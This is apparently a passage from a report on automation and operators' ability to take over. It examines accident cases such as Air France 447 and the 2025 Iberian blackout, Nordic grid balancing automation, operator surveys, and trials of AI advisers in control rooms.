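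The software was only partly to blame for the August 2003 blackout. BTW Media points out that the grid was still within its operating limits just before 15:05, almost an hour after the alarms failed. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability council, traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, including failures to keep trees away from the lines. If FirstEnergy had cut those trees, the blackout would probably not have happened, even with the same operators and the same failed alarms.

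### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders two years later, and the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest, and two copilots take over. |
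| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals block the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. |
| About 02:11:10 | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet, about 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and begins to fall. |
| About 02:11:40 | The captain returns. |
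| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

The pilots had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the crash, but much less useful time. The aircraft went from steady cruise to a continuous stall warning in only 46 seconds. Until then, the pilots only had to hold roughly the same pitch and thrust to keep it flying, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute.

The crew had to take over because the airspeed readings were wrong. The flight director reappeared intermittently and sometimes showed nose-up commands, which the BEA thought might have made the copilot's inputs seem right to him. Later, when the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the sensor data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The crew never identified the stall, although the warning had been sounding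 for most of a minute.

The BEA listed a lack of practical training in manual handling at high altitude, and in dealing with wrong airspeed readings, among the factors behind the crew's response. Neither copilot had trained for this fault at high altitude, where an aircraft handles differently. When the automation disconnected, the aircraft also lost its usual protection against stalls.

Of the four disasters, the Air France crash is the one where practice would have been most likely to help, but it would have to be the right practice. Ebbatson counted hand-flown approaches, which take place in thick air near the ground with working instruments. A pilot could make twenty of them a month and still have no experience of a sudden autopilot disconnection at 35,000 feet at night. The Air France crew's first half-minute was probably less unusual than it looks, since nearly all of Casner's 747 pilots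 also set off the stall warning when their airspeed readings failed. Unlike the Air France crew, those pilots went on to solve the problem.

### Qantas 32, 2010

Seventeen months later, an engine on an Airbus A380 broke apart four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. None of the 469 people on board was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report in 2013.

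| Time (Singapore) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:57 | The aircraft takes off for Sydney. |
| 10:01 | The engine fails at about 7,000 feet. The captain has the autopilot stop the climb and hold the heading. |
| Next 50 minutes | The crew fly a holding pattern and work through the warning messages. |
| Before the approach | They calculate the landing distance and test by hand how the aircraft handles. |
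| Final approach | The autopilot disconnects more than once. At about 800 feet the captain leaves it off and flies by hand. |
| 11:46 | The aircraft lands and stops about 150 metres from the end of the runway. |

The captain was following the automation well in the first minute. He expected the automatic thrust control to reduce power as the aircraft levelled off. It had stopped working, but he noticed and pulled the levers back himself, unlike the crews in Strauch's three landing accidents.

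The computers then presented dozens of messages, a flood of warnings much like the one at Milford Haven. The crew still worked through them, and skill was only part of the reason. The aircraft could stay in the air for well over an hour. The cockpit held five pilots instead of the usual number, because one captain was there to check the commander and another to supervise the checker. Each message also showed which system had failed and what to do about it, whereas the two people at Milford Haven had a screen full of undifferentiated alarms and a false reading.

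The pilots also chose not to follow some procedures that called for moving fuel between tanks, because they could not be sure the fuel system was still intact after the damage. They had the skill, the awareness and, above all, the time to make that judgement. A crew trained only to carry out the procedures on the screen might have pumped fuel towards a leak.

No one knows whether a less practised crew would have lost the aircraft. The ATSB's investigators concentrated on the engine, with good reason, since other A380s had the same type, and traced the failure to a badly machined oil pipe. As a result, they explained the engine failure in great detail but said much less about why the crew succeeded.

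### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators to investigate, led by experts from two companies unaffected by the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, presents the panel's conclusions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers them in more detail, summarizing the full 472-page report.

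The grid collapsed because voltage rose too high, the first such collapse in Europe. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in alternating current without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Generators do some of this automatically. Grid operators can also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb it. In Spain, operators switched both the reactors and the power lines by hand.

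Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. For half an hour, operators at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, worked manually to calm the swings while keeping the voltage steady. A Spanish government committee published a log of their actions.

| Time | On the grid | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:08 to 11:20 | Small swings | Connected three lines that had been out of use |
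| 12:03 to 12:08 | Strong swings, about one every 1.7 seconds, with low voltage | Arranged lower exports to France, connected five lines, disconnected four reactors |
| 12:16 to 12:25 | The swings return, then slower and larger ones follow from 12:19 to 12:22 | Cut exports further, connected two lines, disconnected four more reactors |
| 12:22 to 12:28 | Voltage climbs but stays within limits | Connected five reactors from 12:26 and called up a gas-fired plant |

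The operators calmed the swings by following a protocol agreed with the French grid operator, and ENTSO-E's panel judged that the measures had worked. But reducing the power that lines carry raises voltage, and so does connecting more lines. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español* (2025) acknowledges this side effect and explains that calming the swings had to come first. The company is an interested party, and much of its account blames power stations for not absorbing enough reactive power. That complaint has some independent backing, because the panel also found that voltage support from conventional power stations had been ineffective.

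The operators seem to have understood that their options were narrowing. According to Red Eléctrica, they saw that the measures had left them less room to control voltage and looked for a power station in the south that could help. This was a sensible remedy, but the fastest station needed an hour and a half and would have connected at 14:00, about 90 minutes too late.

The reactors were quicker to connect. Operators had disconnected eight during the swings, and by 12:28 they had reconnected three of these and two others. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse, but it is unclear whether a better-practised crew would have connected more reactors between 12:28 and 12:32.

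Operators might have been able to act earlier, but they would have needed a reason. Voltage was within the permitted range, and swings over the previous hour had shown that it could drop sharply. The Spanish government's committee says voltage was falling at 12:30, while Red Eléctrica describes a continuing rise. Investigators had months to study the data and still describe the trend differently, so it is hard to fault operators for not acting on it.

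Red Eléctrica had far more time to make an earlier decision. The evening before the blackout, a generating unit in Andalusia that was supposed to help control voltage became unavailable. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Red Eléctrica replaced the unit overnight, then checked the grid's security in the morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. This was a planning judgement, and faster responses from control room operators would not have changed it.

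At 12:32:00, 84 seconds before the blackout, the voltage began to rise quickly across the Spanish grid. At one substation it rose from 413 to 428 kilovolts in 57 seconds. Many solar and wind plants were reducing their output and, under Spanish rules, absorbing less reactive power as a result.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The rapid rise begins. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. |
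| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses. |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected, some before they were supposed to. Spain's highest permitted voltage, 435 kilovolts, was at or just below the level at which plants could lawfully disconnect.

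Gouverneur puts the point of no return after the third group of disconnections, at about 12:33:18. That gave the operators 78 seconds from the start of the rise. Their own pace a few minutes earlier gives a rough idea of what they needed. Voltage had started climbing at 12:22, and the first reactor went back in at 12:26. If they again needed about four minutes, the time margin was:

1.3 minutes − 4 minutes = −2.7 minutes

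The four minutes are not a measured reaction time, because the operators were busy with other parts of the grid and the earlier rise was less alarming. Even a crew twice as fast would have been too late, and it would also have had to switch several reactors in the right places. Counting from the first big disconnection, the operators had 21 seconds. No amount of practice would let people do this in that time, and the panel instead recommended automatic control of the reactors because switching them by hand had taken too long.

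Both countries had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when generation falls short. These worked as designed but did not help, because they were designed for falling frequency, and disconnecting customers raises the voltage. Europe's incident classification scale did not count the overvoltage that blacked out both countries as a voltage violation, because a violation must last at least 30 seconds to count. A passage of the final report, reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026), notes that voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds.

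The central failure in the Iberian blackout was in controlling voltage. Popular explanations also included a shortage of heavy spinning generators, whose inertia slows changes in frequency, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that much more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid.

Engineers already knew how to automate reactor switching, unlike the leftover tasks that Bainbridge described, and it sometimes had to be done faster than a person could manage. Automating it is probably right, but Spanish operators will then switch reactors by hand less often and get less practice for when the automatic switching fails.

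### The five events compared

| Event | What automation was doing | Time people had | What they mainly lacked | Would more practice have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Controlling levels and raising alarms | About five hours | Correct information, then awareness | Perhaps, if it covered diagnosis and when to shut down |
| North America, 2003 | Reporting line failures to operators | 60 minutes from the first line, 24 after they suspected the computers | Awareness, then a rehearsed response | Probably, if it covered dead alarms and disconnecting customers |
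| Air France 447, 2009 | Flying the aircraft | 46 seconds to the continuous stall warning | Training for this event, and an understanding of the stall | Quite likely, if it covered high altitude and wrong airspeeds |
| Qantas 32, 2010 | Flying, and listing faults with procedures | 1 hour 45 minutes | Nothing decisive | Crew succeeded |
| Iberia, to 12:32 | Part of voltage control | About half an hour | Fast ways to lower the voltage | Possibly, but operators had no clear cue |
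| Iberia, after 12:32 | Protecting equipment and disconnecting customers | 78 seconds | Time | No |

More time did not reliably lead to a better result. The Milford Haven operators had hours, and the pipeline controllers in Strauch's Michigan case had most of a day. Extra time helps people who know something is wrong and have the information to find it. The Qantas crew knew at once, but in Ohio most of the hour passed before anyone in the control room knew there was a problem.

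More routine manual work would not plausibly have been enough in any of the four disasters. Running the debutaniser by hand for an hour every shift, as Strobhar suggested for refineries, would maintain an operator's feel for the column, but it might not prepare them for a valve that the screen shows as open when it is shut. The pilots in Casner's study had similar trouble when familiar emergencies took them by surprise.

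The column on what people lacked also leaves out skill decay because the investigators did not name it as a cause. They blamed training that people had never received, poor displays, poor maintenance and equipment that was too slow. Citing Air France 447 as proof that automation erodes flying skill goes beyond what the BEA found.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators and their readers know the outcome before they begin. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that this knowledge affects judgement. He gave people descriptions of historical events and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Those who had been told which outcome occurred rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know.

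According to the Spanish log, operators disconnected a reactor at Morata, near Madrid, at 12:24. Two rounds of swings had just pulled the voltage down, and removing a reactor was the normal response to low voltage. The operators reconnected it four minutes later, and four minutes after that the voltage rise that led to the blackout began. The disconnection looks like a blunder in hindsight because we know a blackout followed.

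A timeline makes this worse, because it leaves out everything that turned out not to matter. The 2003 table above has eleven rows, but during the same three hours FirstEnergy's operators also dealt with routine calls, maintenance and low voltages that their colleagues had seen before. The phone call at 14:32 must have stood out much less in the control room than it does in the table.

Investigators can reduce the bias by asking what each person could see at each moment, as the BEA did with the flight director. They can also put other crews through the same event in a simulator, though crews who have read about a famous accident are no longer naive. Neither method removes the bias from the choice of what to investigate. The ENTSO-E panel traced reactive power in great detail, and its published root causes include slow manual switching but nothing about the skill of the people doing it. This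 omission is weak evidence that their skill was adequate, because the panel's task was technical. Gouverneur also reported that the panel had significant difficulty obtaining good records from several Spanish network and generating companies.

### Lost skill or missing training

To show that a skill decayed, an investigator would need to know that the person once had it, how long they had gone without using it, and that they had lost it. A flight recorder or control-room log provides only partial evidence of the loss, and that evidence is ambiguous because surprise, confusion or a bad display can also make a person fail.

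The BEA established from training records that the copilots had never practised this fault at high altitude, which makes missing training a better explanation than skill decay. But the copilots had presumably learned something about stalls earlier in their careers. Some of that knowledge may have faded, and investigators could not tell from the wreckage how much.

Most records also show only whether someone passed. The weaker pilots in Ebbatson's study had all just passed their annual check. If one of them had crashed a month later, the file would have shown a qualified pilot with a clean record. An investigator could have concluded that a sound skill had decayed, when it had already been poor at the check and perhaps for years before.

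It is hard to predict whether accounts of these disasters will understate or overstate the role of skill decay. Skill decay may have contributed undetectably to some of them, in which case accident reports understate it. But writers who already believe in it can find it in almost any failed takeover, because operators of automated systems have nearly always had little recent practice.

### The takeovers nobody counted

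Investigators examine disasters and sometimes dramatic escapes like Qantas 32, but nobody writes a report when an operator notices a stuck valve, opens the bypass and mentions it at the handover. Accident files therefore contain nearly all the worst failures and almost none of the successes, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose investigators examine ten failed takeovers and find that in eight of them the operator had not done the task by hand for a year. That looks like strong evidence for skill decay. Now suppose someone counts all 1,000 takeovers in the same period:

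| Operator's recent practice | Takeovers | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for a year | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Some | 200 | 2 | 1% |

Practice made no difference to the failure rate. Unpractised operators accounted for eight of the ten failures because they handled most of the takeovers. If each group had handled 400 takeovers, with the same eight and two failures, the unpractised operators would have failed four times as often. The accident files would look identical in both cases.

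The Air France 447 investigation is unusual because the BEA looked for comparable events. It studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Stall warnings sounded in most of them, and the crews do not seem to have carried out the memorised steps for the fault, but all 13 aircraft flew on safely. The sample included only flights with both a crew report and usable recordings, so one crash in 14 is not a true crash rate. Still, crews often handled this fault imperfectly and nearly always flew on safely, which suggests that the usual safety margin was wide and that the crew of flight 447 exceeded it through a rarer combination of responses.

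No comparable set exists for the grid cases. Companies told the Spanish government's committee about earlier spells of unstable voltage on 31 January, 19 March, and 22 and 24 April 2025. None of them ended in a blackout. Operators may have skilfully steadied the grid on those days, or the voltage may have settled by itself. Even on 28 April, the day of the blackout, the same operators calmed two rounds of swings within twenty minutes, which would have counted as a success if the voltage had held.

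## Grid operators' accounts of their changing work

Accident investigators seldom look at ordinary shifts, but operators can describe them, including what they still do by hand. The Nordic countries are a good place to ask because the four Nordic grid companies have published descriptions of control room work before and after they handed one of its main routine tasks to an algorithm. The change took place on 4 March 2025 (date confirmed in Statnett's *Report on balancing 2026*, 2026).

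### Balancing by telephone

The task was to activate manual reserves, which are power stations and large consumers that have offered to change their output or demand at a stated price. Automatic control corrects small imbalances within seconds. Manual reserves cover larger ones that operators can partly foresee, such as an hour with less wind than forecast. Until March 2025, operators at Statnett in Norway and Svenska kraftnät in Sweden jointly chose the reserves for both countries, as well as for Finland and eastern Denmark. The Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2024), the companies' own description of the process, gives the timing for each hour.

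| Time before the hour | What the operators did |
|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Compared producers' plans and offers with forecasts and the current trend, and estimated how much power would be missing or left over |
| 30 to 40 minutes | Agreed which offers to use and adjusted the exchange over the undersea cables |
| About 15 minutes | Made the final choice, normally taking the cheapest offers first |
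| During the hour | Followed the trend and kept adjusting |

They passed on most of these decisions by telephone. They also phoned producers to bring forward or delay planned changes in output, because too many changes exactly on the hour would disturb the frequency.

Operators relied a good deal on experience. On a typical morning, consumption rises and the flow through the cables changes around the hour. Operators knew that this would lower the frequency but not in which minute, so they often let it run slightly above 50 hertz beforehand. If they let it run too high, they used up the room that the automatic reserves needed and left the grid more exposed to high frequency. Judging how high to let it run is the kind of refinement that Bainbridge expected people to lose when they stop using a skill.

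### Balancing by algorithm

The companies now balance in periods of 15 minutes. Statnett's *Balanseringsprosess og fallback* (June 2024) explained to Norwegian producers how this would work. Every 10 seconds, software calculates the imbalance in each price area. At least every five minutes, it forecasts the imbalance for the next two hours and works out how much reserve power to request. Another program removes offers that would overload local lines. A common Nordic algorithm then selects the cheapest combination of offers that the grid can carry. Statnett's system checks the result and sends out the orders electronically. In normal operation, Statnett expected its operators mainly to watch their screens and check that everything was in order.

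Operators still do some work manually. According to the Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025), they can block individual offers. They also arrange support from other grid companies by telephone and order reserves directly if a power station trips between two runs of the algorithm. These direct orders give them some practice in fast balancing, but less than the old job did. In Norway, for example, when the algorithm's selection falls short, the software proposes further offers and the operator approves them, which takes much less skill than estimating the imbalance and finding the offers.

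Direct orders also leave little time for thought. After the largest single fault that the grid should withstand, the companies must restore the frequency within 15 minutes. A standard manual reserve can take 12.5 minutes to reach full power. An operator who had only these reserves would therefore have very little time to notice the fault, diagnose it and place the order:

15 − 12.5 = 2.5 minutes

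Automatic reserves and some faster manual ones ease the pressure. Missing the target would not by itself black out the grid, but it would leave the grid vulnerable to a second fault.

### When the algorithm fails

Statnett listed nine ways the new process could fail. Other software handles some of these failures. For example, if the common algorithm returns no usable result, a local program selects Norwegian offers. If electronic ordering fails, operators phone the producers and ask for a total amount of power in an area, and each producer decides which of its power stations will supply it.

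In the last scenario, operators go back to balancing entirely by hand. This is close to the job they did every hour before March 2025, but they would have a quarter of the time for each round, the market systems would be down, and they might not have done it for months. The layers of backup software make this situation rarer, but they also remove the smaller failures that operators could have practised on.

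To allow for the shortage of time, Statnett's system sends producers an empty test order before each quarter-hour and sets off an alarm if a reply is missing. Operators in Ohio had no such warning when their alarm program stopped in 2003.

Recognising a bad decision by the algorithm may be harder. Before the launch, the companies ran it alongside the operators without letting it control anything, and Fingrid (2024), the Finnish grid company, presented results from this trial. In 77% of quarter-hours, the algorithm activated reserves to raise output in one area and lower it in another at the same time, compared with 21% for the operators. The operators started from the region's net imbalance, after one area's surplus had cancelled another's shortage. The algorithm also made more small activations.

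Neither method is necessarily wrong, but experienced operators watching the new process will see many orders they would not have given. As Bainbridge warned, they can only judge whether an order looks acceptable. They learned to do so under a different way of balancing the grid, and newer colleagues will lack even that experience.

The companies were cautious about the changeover. They postponed it from December 2024, and Svenska kraftnät's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* announced that the companies would buy extra automatic reserves for the launch. Svenska kraftnät also planned extra staff around the clock. For the first three days, the companies could have returned to manual balancing within three hours of deciding to. These precautions protected the grid while every operator still knew how to balance it manually. A failure in 2030 would be harder to handle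 because some operators on shift will never have done so.

### Busier now, watching later

Svensson and her colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden asked operators and other specialists what they thought of the changes in grid operators' work, using 18 interviews and a questionnaire completed by 15 operators at Nordic grid companies. The journal article *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) later reported the questionnaire results.

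The interviews are mostly about nuclear power. Svensson and colleagues reported in 2024 on the first 16 people interviewed, of whom 11 worked in nuclear power and only three in grid operation. Eleven of the 16 expected operators to become observers, but this is weak evidence about grids because so few of them worked in grid operation. Six people worried about how operators would keep their skills. Of the three from grid operation, two welcomed automation, while the third could not imagine AI managing anything so complex.

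Most questionnaire respondents said the grid had become less predictable, mainly because of wind and other renewable power. A balancing engineer found the work harder and more stressful, and another pointed out that fewer reserves were available. Shorter trading periods added to the pressure because operators would have to do four times an hour what they had done once. The first engineer thought this impossible without automating everything.

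The same group expected their jobs to become very different. Balancing operators thought software would do most of their present tasks. An engineer on duty, who oversees the whole shift, described the future role as taking over when the systems fail, and wanted more training for rare events. One grid specialist interviewed foresaw "a more withdrawn role in everyday tasks" and expected stepping in to become harder, because operators would have no software to support them at that moment and might no longer feel comfortable in the role.

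A more volatile grid is making operators busier, and the automation that relieves them is likely to make them more passive, though they may still be busy with other work. Several respondents expected more positions in the control room and more complex calculations. Others mentioned solving local bottlenecks in advance and checking forecasts. One interviewee said that decisions would move to an earlier stage, such as choosing the input data for the algorithm. An operator could work full shifts of this kind for a year without balancing the grid by hand. A manager who used workload to judge whether operators were in practice would then be misled.

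New operators may lose the most from automation. One interviewee explained that much of today's training happens on the job, as operators make decisions and run the system. Once software makes those decisions, the company has to provide and pay for that practice separately. The effect will also differ between roles. The switching engineers, who reroute power, reported no change in their tasks.

### Fifteen opinions about tools

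The respondents were more positive about future tools than about the ones they had. The table converts Svensson's percentages into numbers of people.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated tools will become more common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| My tasks will change when they arrive | 11 | 4 | 0 |
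| I am optimistic about them | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

Operators complained that new tools arrive with faults and little training. An engineer on duty said that so many events trigger alarms of the same priority that operators cannot tell which to react to. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had criticised a similar problem at Milford Haven nearly 30 years earlier. Another engineer expected that with more automation, operators would mainly learn to fix bugs and understand algorithms, and doubted that they wanted to.

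Unreliable tools frustrate operators but also lead them to check the results and sometimes do the work themselves. If the tools improve as much as these operators hope, the operators will have less reason to do either. Automation complacency is a risk with tools that are nearly always right, so operators who are frustrated now may still become complacent later.

Nine of the fifteen people in Svensson's study were optimistic, but fifteen people cannot represent all Nordic grid operators. Even if she had picked them at random, the true share of optimists could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Instead, a contact at each company passed on the questionnaire. Some contacts never replied, and the companies keep the number of operators secret, so nobody knows how many people chose not to answer.

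A survey this small is still useful for finding problems. If one operator reports that a tool keeps failing or that nobody explained it, the company has something specific to investigate, regardless of how many colleagues agree. Operators can also reliably report which decisions they no longer make.

Operators are much less reliable about their own skill. Gillen's airline pilots overrated their flying, and a grid operator who has not balanced by hand for a year has had no chance to notice a decline. One power system analyst wondered about the manual procedures, "will we forget how to do it without automation?" The questionnaire could not answer that. Most respondents were also anticipating automatic balancing, so their answers are largely predictions.

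Operators share Bainbridge's worries, but their agreement does not independently confirm them. Svensson suggests that operators may know about the risks from events such as the 2003 blackout. People who have heard that automation erodes skill are likely to mention it when a researcher asks about automation.

To find out whether skill has declined, researchers would need to have operators balance a simulated hour by hand and score the result. The best comparison would be with the same people's scores from before March 2025. Without those, researchers could repeat the test over the next few years to see whether scores fall among operators who no longer balance the grid by hand. They could also compare veterans with people hired since the change, though a gap could reflect years of experience instead.

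### Inexperience, workload and fatigue

Operator passivity is a lesser concern in some control rooms. Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022), in *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*, surveyed 20 grid operators for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They wanted to know why so many new tools for operators had failed to catch on, and thought that developers might not understand what leads to mistakes in the control room. The operators said the most common vulnerabilities during a shift were inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue.

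The high workload matches the Nordic operators' descriptions of more demanding and stressful work. Overload or fatigue could impair a takeover even when the operator's skills are intact, and adding practice sessions to a crowded roster might make fatigue worse. Inexperience, which is a separate problem from skill decay, makes automation riskier because software that handles routine faults removes the easiest way to gain experience.

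The survey has the same limits as the Nordic one. It shows how often 20 people feel tired, overloaded or out of their depth, but not how many errors follow. Operators may also find it easier to report tiredness than to notice that they have stopped checking a reliable program.

### An adviser that one engineer ignored

Researchers at the same laboratory have tried out ACAT, the laboratory's prototype AI adviser. Grid operators regularly run a contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if a particular line or generator failed. If it shows an overload or a voltage problem, they have to find a remedy. ACAT uses a neural network to recommend a sequence of control actions.

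Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested ACAT in a realistic control room with a single participant. He was a research engineer with control-room experience, and he played three roles at once. In trials of about ten minutes, he identified the problem, chose a remedy and carried it out on a simulated grid. He solved each scenario once with ACAT and once without, on different days. The researchers timed him, counted his actions, asked how much he trusted the advice and used his heart rate to estimate mental effort.

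The operator was slightly faster without ACAT, but the difference could easily have been chance. His mental effort seemed to rise a little earlier in the trials with ACAT. He often disregarded its advice and relied on the operations manual and his own knowledge, for practical reasons. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. Some of its remedies also differed from normal operating practice.

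Wenskovitch and colleagues fairly described this as a trial of their method on an early prototype. With one participant, "no significant difference" means very little. The test also could not reveal any effect on takeover readiness, because someone who ignores an adviser keeps doing the work themselves. Operators would risk losing skill with a later version whose advice was good enough to follow.

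### GridOptions

TenneT, the Dutch grid company, has put an AI tool called GridOptions into use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* calls it the first AI-based decision support in the control room of a transmission system operator.

GridOptions helps operators deal with overloaded lines. They can often relieve a line by changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation, so that the power takes other routes. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. But each change affects flows elsewhere in ways that are hard to predict, and there are far too many combinations for a person to try.

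The tool searches for useful combinations of actions and scores them on several goals. It keeps a varied set of good plans, not just the highest-scoring one, and shows the operator evidence for and against each. Suppose tomorrow's forecast puts a line at 108% of its limit. One plan might cut the load to 97% with two switching actions but leave a neighbouring line near its limit. Another might cut it to 90% but require six actions at three substations. The operator decides whether the larger margin is worth the extra switching. If the tool showed only the second plan, the operator would have to accept or reject it with nothing to compare it to.

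This design keeps the operator's judgement in use, which is an advantage over a single recommendation, but it gives less practice in devising plans. An operator who compares ready-made plans every day may become good at spotting their weaknesses and still struggle to devise one when the tool is down.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that in early 2025 GridOptions covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but planning the next day. It also reports that even simple switching plans could reduce congestion on lines by 10 to 20%. This figure measures the effect on the grid, not how often operators choose one of the plans or how well they would manage without them. TenneT staff were also involved in both *A Conceptual Framework* and the next study, so an outside evaluation would be valuable.

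In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis written at TenneT, Koster (2025) describes GridOptions as one-way assistance: the tool gives context and recommendations, but the operator cannot work on a plan together with it. He found operators under growing pressure, with information scattered across many systems, and noted that isolated AI modules add to the clutter. The Nordic operators also complained of having too many tools. TenneT says it aims to strengthen operators' skills rather than replace the operators, but they would have to be tested to show whether it succeeds.

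### How much authority the software has

Elsewhere, operators still pick switching plans by hand from experience, as *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (May 2026) described at two European grid companies. GridOptions can only advise operators, and ACAT was a prototype whose one user could ignore it.

The Nordic balancing algorithm has far more authority than any of these. Its selections go out as orders every 15 minutes without an operator's approval, though it is a market calculation that follows set rules and did not learn from data. Whether software counts as AI matters little for skill decay, because operators lose practice whenever software does the task for them. So far, conventional automation has taken over much more of their work than AI has.

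The safeguard in GridOptions could become much weaker as AI tools get faster. Koster wants operators and AI to make decisions jointly, including urgent ones. Operators can reasonably compare several plans the day before, but when a line is overloading they may have time to read only one, even if the screen still shows every option.

*A Conceptual Framework* describes a design by Marot and colleagues that addresses part of this problem. Their software warns the operator in advance when its confidence in its own action is low, which gives the operator time to study the grid before taking over. The warning affects the time margin in the same way as the added alarm in the cooling-pump example. But if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong action, the operator gets no early warning and has to find the mistake unaided.

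## Studies of people who work with AI

In chemical plants, nuclear plants and power grids, some AI advises the operator and some acts on the process directly. An operator who receives a recommended valve setting still moves the valve and sees how the process responds. When the AI moves the valve itself, the operator doesn't get that practice or feedback.

### What AI does in plants

The best-known AI that acts on a chemical plant controls a distillation column in Japan. In early 2022, the automation supplier Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let it run the column for 35 consecutive days. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the system permanently in 2023. The software learned by trial and error on a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. It keeps liquid levels steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed to do both,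 so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand around the clock. Yokogawa reported that the AI used about 40% less steam than manual control.

Running this column by hand was one of the leftover tasks Bainbridge described. It was tedious but kept operators in practice. Yokogawa published results for energy and product quality, but no test of how well operators could still run the column by hand. In 2025 it reported that several such programs were controlling part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, so more operators are losing this kind of work.

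Nuclear companies have mostly used AI for work away from the controls. PG&E, for example, introduced a generative AI tool that searches technical documents at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. Research groups have tested software closer to the controls in simulators. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which software helped 32 graduate students choose the right procedure for an abnormal event. The students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster. Another team's emergency software, which follows fixed rules, removed 95% of the tasks in scenario tests. A crew with that much help would have more time to think in an emergency, but would hardly ever practice the tasks the software had taken over.

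### AI advice in a formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. The second also had prioritised alarms, and the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same setup as the third plus AI advice, so comparing these two groups shows what the AI added.

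The AI combined two models. The first, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, detected a fault early, identified the cause and cut the written procedure down to the steps that applied. The second used reinforcement learning to suggest an exact controller setting. If that setting fell outside the first model's expected range, the screen showed only the range. Participants made every adjustment themselves.

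Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The third was a cooling failure that set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator dealt with it.

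The researchers analysed data from 87 people. In the two simpler faults, people with AI advice reacted sooner, recovered faster and had fewer alarms than those with on-screen procedures, which would increase an operator's time margin. But the AI did not significantly change how many people failed, and nearly everyone handled the first fault successfully with or without it.

During the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged significantly more alarms but did not differ significantly on the other nine measures. One significant result in ten could easily be chance. Amazu and colleagues also used two statistical models to estimate each group's probability of success, and each model gave a different group the highest probability.

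| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, plus AI advice | 31% | 45% |

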